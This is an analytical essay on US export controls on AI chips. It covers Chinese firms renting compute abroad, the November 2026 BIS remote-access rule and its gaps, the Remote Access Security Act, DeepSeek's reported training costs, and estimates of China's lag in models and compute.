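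Tan gives several arguments for waiting to cut off China's access to rented compute. Washington can do so quickly if Chinese AI becomes more threatening, but only once, and an early cut-off would push China to build its own chips faster. China might also retaliate. It restricted exports of rare earths after the United States extended its export controls in 2025, and it makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. Meanwhile, cloud providers could let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing. Providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, but they can, and American surveillance law lets the government collect information from US providers about foreigners abroad.

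The intelligence argument is weakest for rentals from non-American providers, which make up most of the known cases. Washington has a harder time compelling a Malaysian or Japanese provider to cooperate than an American one, and if Tan is right, Chinese companies choose non-American providers partly for that reason.

Critics of open rental reply that a cut-off comes too late. A developer needs a large cluster for the weeks or months of a training run, and can then download the model and keep it even after losing access. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored a bill to restrict rentals, calls rentals the "weakest link" in the controls.

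The reply is right about finished models, but developers need more compute for the next one. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July Moonshot was already planning Kimi K4, a much larger successor, and looking for more Blackwell chips. Cutting off rentals now could still delay K4, but it would not affect K3. The power to cut off access therefore has some value, but each month of waiting gives Chinese developers time to finish more models.

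### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence from anyone who exports restricted chips, or passes them on abroad, if they know that a data center will use them to supply "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered in China or has its ultimate parent there. The data center can be anywhere in the world. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the rule just by asking no questions.

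The text sets the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, totaled across all the chips involved. That equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. A cluster of 760 H100s would need more than a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is far below what a frontier developer uses. The smallest known deal, INF Tech's, involves 2,300 chips, whose total TPP is about seven times the threshold.

The rule also requires a data center's owner or operator to get a licence if the data center starts supplying significant compute to Chinese companies after it has received its chips. Owners and operators whose data centers were already doing this before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt because BIS considers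 them less of a threat.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for all restricted chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this country requirement if the sellers report the shipments, but not from the rest of the rule. An American cloud company can therefore send chips to its own data center in Malaysia without that licence, but it still needs a licence to supply ByteDance with more than the threshold.

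The legal status of past rentals is less clear. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". Providers that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may therefore have to defend deals they thought were lawful.

### Limits on customers instead of countries

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had taken a broader approach, dividing the world into three tiers. Close allies could import chips freely, China and other adversaries remained cut off, and most countries fell in between. Each country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). A country could double its allowance by adopting controls like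 America's, and cloud companies vetted by the US government could build data centers outside the cap.

Companies were to start complying in May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

The old rule limited how many chips a country could have, almost regardless of who used them. Malaysia was in the middle tier, and ByteDance's 36,000 B200s have a combined TPP of about 1.3 billion, so that project alone would have exceeded the country's basic three-year allowance. It could have gone ahead only with a larger allowance or special approval. BIS could have enforced the cap without finding out that ByteDance was the customer. But the cap would also have held back Swiss and Indian companies with no connection to China. Those companies face no cap under the new rule, but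 enforcement now depends on knowing who the customer is.

### Where the new rule could fail

A Chinese company can hide its identity by renting through a shell company registered elsewhere and disguising where its users connect from. The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, but a provider that checks thoroughly may lose its best customer. Megaspeed, which rented chips to Alibaba, passed Nvidia's checks at first.

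A company could rent 10,500 H100s and stay under the threshold by splitting the order into 750 chips at each of 14 separate sites, provided the sites had no other Chinese customers. But chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites for that purpose could turn them into what the rule calls linked data centers, which share work as a single system and count together. Small separate clusters are more useful for inference, including the part of training in which copies of a model attempt many problems independently. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the way BIS adds up chips to be major subjects in the public comments, which close in January 2027.

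Companies could also abuse the exemption for recommender systems. ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large ones, and chips that rank videos can also train language models. Above the threshold, switching the chips to training would require a licence, but an inspector visiting the building would see the same servers either way.

The licences may be the biggest weakness. BIS will review applications case by case, as it does for the H200. Beijing has kept most H200s out of China, but it has no such control over chips that stay in Malaysia, so if the US administration licenses large rentals, Chinese companies can use the chips immediately. The administration has changed its mind about chip sales before, and it could trade rental licences for concessions from China.

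BIS also has to process the applications and catch those who don't apply. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS was already struggling to check compliance for hardware alone. The new rule adds licences for five countries and a new kind of violation. The sampling and location checks that could expose smuggling wouldn't detect it, because a rented chip is where it should be. BIS would need customer records, and cloud providers will have to do much of the checking.

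The threatened penalties may make up for some of this. Commerce says it could impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, and could cut off companies that take part. A data center operator that depends on Nvidia for its next generation of chips has a strong reason to take the threat seriously.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule works through chip exports, so it does not clearly cover data centers in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by giving BIS authority over remote access. A first version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised bill, but the Senate's version is still in committee.

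IAPS says the Senate bill covers only services that rent out basic computing infrastructure, so a Chinese developer could avoid it by training on a platform that the cloud provider manages. IAPS recommends adding such platforms. The House bill appears to cover finished software as well, which could give BIS power over foreigners' access to American AI models.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the November rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The committee had asked for both a licence requirement and the Act. A later administration can withdraw the rule as easily as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. The Act would be harder to undo, but it would authorize BIS to restrict rentals without requiring it to. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress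 ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

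## What DeepSeek and later Chinese models show

DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 the next month. Both came close to the best American models, and DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed. Models released since then can be used to test both that conclusion and the predictions that defenders of the controls made in reply.

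### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training the model at $5.576 million. Training took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour. That much computing takes about eight weeks on the company's cluster of 2,048 H800s.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality, took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took, mostly because of V3's design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so V3 needed roughly an eleventh of the arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of that arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes faster than 16-bit ones.

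The number of hours is believable. By the usual rule of thumb, V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each chip would have averaged about a third of its rated 16-bit speed, typical for a large training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates 2.5 million hours from general formulas for training costs.

But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff, data and the purchase of the chips, which would have cost about $51 million at $25,000 each. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) puts the final run at perhaps a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. On that basis, the compute used to develop V3 was worth at least $28 million.

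DeepSeek also had far more than 2,048 chips. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, who defended the controls in a January 2025 essay, wrote that it ran a cluster of 10,000 A100s and reportedly had another 50,000 H800s. SemiAnalysis gave a similar total but thought it was a mixture of H800s, H100s and H20s. Exporting the H100s to China would have been illegal. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s and had tried to get more through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That December, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this. None of these reports shows that smuggled chips trained V3.

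### R1 and the case against the controls

DeepSeek made R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, by training V3 further. R1 matched a level of performance that the first American reasoning model had reached 130 days earlier. Its popularity alarmed investors, and the Nasdaq fell more than 3% on 27 January 2025.

Two days later, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. American companies could buy more chips, while Chinese engineers had to make better use of the ones they had. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the chips and the efficient methods. Brookings acknowledged that the argument depended on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

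DeepSeek showed that the controls could not keep China from building models near the frontier, but it is harder to establish whether they caused its efficiency. The slow link between H800 chips gave DeepSeek a reason to have them communicate while they calculated. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst, also credits scarcity for later Chinese methods that cut the cost of handling long texts about tenfold, according to *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026). But the largest saving in V3 came from its mixture-of-experts design, which Google researchers had used in large models years earlier without a chip shortage.

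Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, supports the controls but agreed with critics in 2025 that DeepSeek's technical advances were real and that Washington had left serious gaps in the rules. He also reported that Huawei had used shell companies to get more than two million AI processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Allen wanted the government to fix such failures, while Brookings wanted it to rely less on controls.

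### Heim and Huang's reply

Heim and Huang's first point was that V3 could not show whether the October 2023 rule worked, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until that rule. This is correct, but it also implies that the 2022 rule failed. Chips bought before the 2023 rule are also a weaker explanation for each new model, since the rule is now three years old.

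They also argued that controls act with a delay. In early 2025 Chinese companies were still using data centers they had built before the restrictions. The shortage would hurt when those data centers needed replacing, especially if the next generation of models took 100,000 chips to train. So far, Chinese developers haven't needed that many. Cunningham estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming it used as much text as a comparable Chinese model. Ten thousand H100s could do that in about ten weeks, and Chinese companies could still smuggle or rent that many.

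Their most general argument was that efficiency helps every laboratory, including those already ahead. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result tenfold, a laboratory with 2,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000. Heim and Huang call this the "access effect". A laboratory with 200,000 chips can use the same method to do what would have taken two million, which they call the "performance effect".

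This works only if the larger laboratory learns the method and extra compute still adds useful capability. DeepSeek met the first condition by publishing its methods. The second is less certain, because some tasks have a ceiling that both laboratories eventually reach. A routine coding job, for example, either works or doesn't. Osmonbekov quotes a company that tracks business use of AI, which found that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the American cost. The extra compute matters for the remaining 25%.

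Heim and Huang also expected controls to constrain the whole industry more than any single training run. They wrote that AI companies typically used 60% to 80% of their compute to serve users, and used the same chips to produce training data and run experiments. In February 2025, for example, DeepSeek stopped taking new payments from developers for nearly three weeks because it was short of server capacity.

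Huawei's chips have since eased that shortage. In a leaked transcript of a 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 of them. Cunningham estimates that they could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4 model, or 3 to 5 trillion with the larger one. If 70% of the tokens went to the smaller version, the chips could handle roughly 6 to 10 trillion a day. Cunningham puts paid demand at 3 to 10 trillion a day, so DeepSeek can probably serve its customers, but only by steering most of them to the smaller version.

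Finally, Heim and Huang quoted Liang: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." This is strong evidence that the controls hurt, because Liang had no obvious reason to flatter American policy. Heim and Huang were less convincing when they presented his statement that DeepSeek needed four times the computing power to match the best results as a sign of the gap in compute between the two countries. Liang was describing less efficient training and use of data, which would have left DeepSeek behind even with equal chips. He also said it before V3 came out.

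### The lag since then

If the controls were biting harder, the best Chinese models should have fallen further behind. Trackers usually measure the lag by taking a model's score and looking back to the first day a leading model reached it. Several of them compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. These are a reasonable stand-in for China and the United States because most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. The table draws on Epoch AI, on Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and on two similarly named studies, *How far behind is open-source AI?* and *How far behind are open models?*

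| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Individual models when their weights came out | R1: 130 days; Kimi K3: 95; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Open-weight and closed models on one index | 9.8 months for V3, later 2 to 3.5 |
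| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The lag depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Moonshot had offered the model through its own service since 23 October, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). On that date, it was 52 days behind.

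The choice of tests affects the estimated lag even more, with private tests giving about twice the lag of public ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. The trackers also disagree about the trend. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around the release of R1, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* found the largest gap at the release of V3, less than a month earlier.

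A small difference in score can correspond to a lag of months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) describes a Stanford report that put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. Epoch AI put the average gap in 2026 at four months, equivalent to 8 points on its index, or about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

On this evidence, China's best models are between two and ten months behind, and public tests show no sign that the gap has widened since DeepSeek's breakthrough. At least on those tests, Heim and Huang's prediction has so far failed for these models.

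### China's compute and Huawei's chips

The gap in compute is much larger than the lag in capability. The United States has 74% of the world's compute, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, could power enough of Huawei's Ascend chips to equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images, then used that to estimate how much power the buildings could use and how many chips it would run.

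The Huawei Horinger site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about as much compute as China's entire supply of legally imported and domestically made chips at the end of 2025. The chips ByteDance was reportedly deploying in Malaysia would provide roughly as much compute as the Horinger site has now. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

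Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that it will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh that of the B300. Huawei will therefore produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030.

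Other export controls explain much of this. The United States and its allies restrict sales to China of the machines that print the smallest transistors, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot fit as many on a chip as TSMC can. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

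The Ascend chips perform better in practice than their total computing speed suggests. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in large-scale training. Chinese companies can still train large models on domestic chips. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ operations. The model performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. Training a model on the scale of Kimi K3 would take about seven weeks on 50,000 Ascend 950s and about five days on 50,000 GB300s.

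Some critics argue that the controls backfire by speeding up Huawei. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train them. DeepSeek also adapted V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Each such project improves Huawei's software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as buggy and poorly documented. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* replies that Huawei cannot catch up, since even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's estimate that a 25-fold increase would match Nvidia's output in 2026, but even the smaller gap supports the reply. Huawei lacks manufacturing capacity and memory more than it lacks customers, and Beijing was pressing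 companies to buy Chinese chips even when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell to them. The controls probably do speed up Huawei's software, which could matter in the 2030s if China learns to make better chips.

### Other causes of the lag

Chinese models could lag for reasons other than the export controls. American companies attracted $285.9 billion in private AI investment, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report. Moonshot's latest funding round, a large one for a Chinese developer, raised $3.5 billion. So even without controls, Chinese laboratories might have bought fewer chips than their American rivals. They may also have had fewer researchers with experience of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it doesn't show how large the lag was before them.

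Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, also makes the lag look smaller than it would otherwise be. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek's V3 and R1 among the models that benefited. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of the data it obtained this way, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

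The known amounts of copied text are small compared with a full training set. Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts, according to the law and national security publication Lawfare. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, that would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what V3 trained on. Distillation therefore cannot replace the main part of training, but it can help a great deal afterwards, when developers use far fewer examples to teach a model how to reason and answer.

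DeepSeek's researchers seem to think distillation matters. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that in October 2026 they estimated the American lead, then three to six months, could grow to nine if distillation became impossible. This account is third-hand, and the estimate concerns losing access to American models' answers, not to chips. If the estimate is right, distillation has been hiding some of the damage that the chip controls do. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Michael Kratsios of the White House has argued that distilled models can also appear comparable "on select benchmarks".

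Heim and Huang point out that American laboratories also keep some of their best models private, as does Raschka. Chinese developers tend to publish sooner, so comparing released models may understate the American lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest separating what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other means. Nobody has yet measured the two separately.

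Chinese companies' choices are better evidence that the controls hurt. Cunningham writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, even though Huawei's are legal and Beijing wants companies to use them. Most of Moonshot's Nvidia compute came from data centers outside China, according to Parekh, and the company has now dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Its planned Kimi K4 model will be an early test of whether a leading Chinese developer can keep pace when it can no longer easily rent Blackwell chips.
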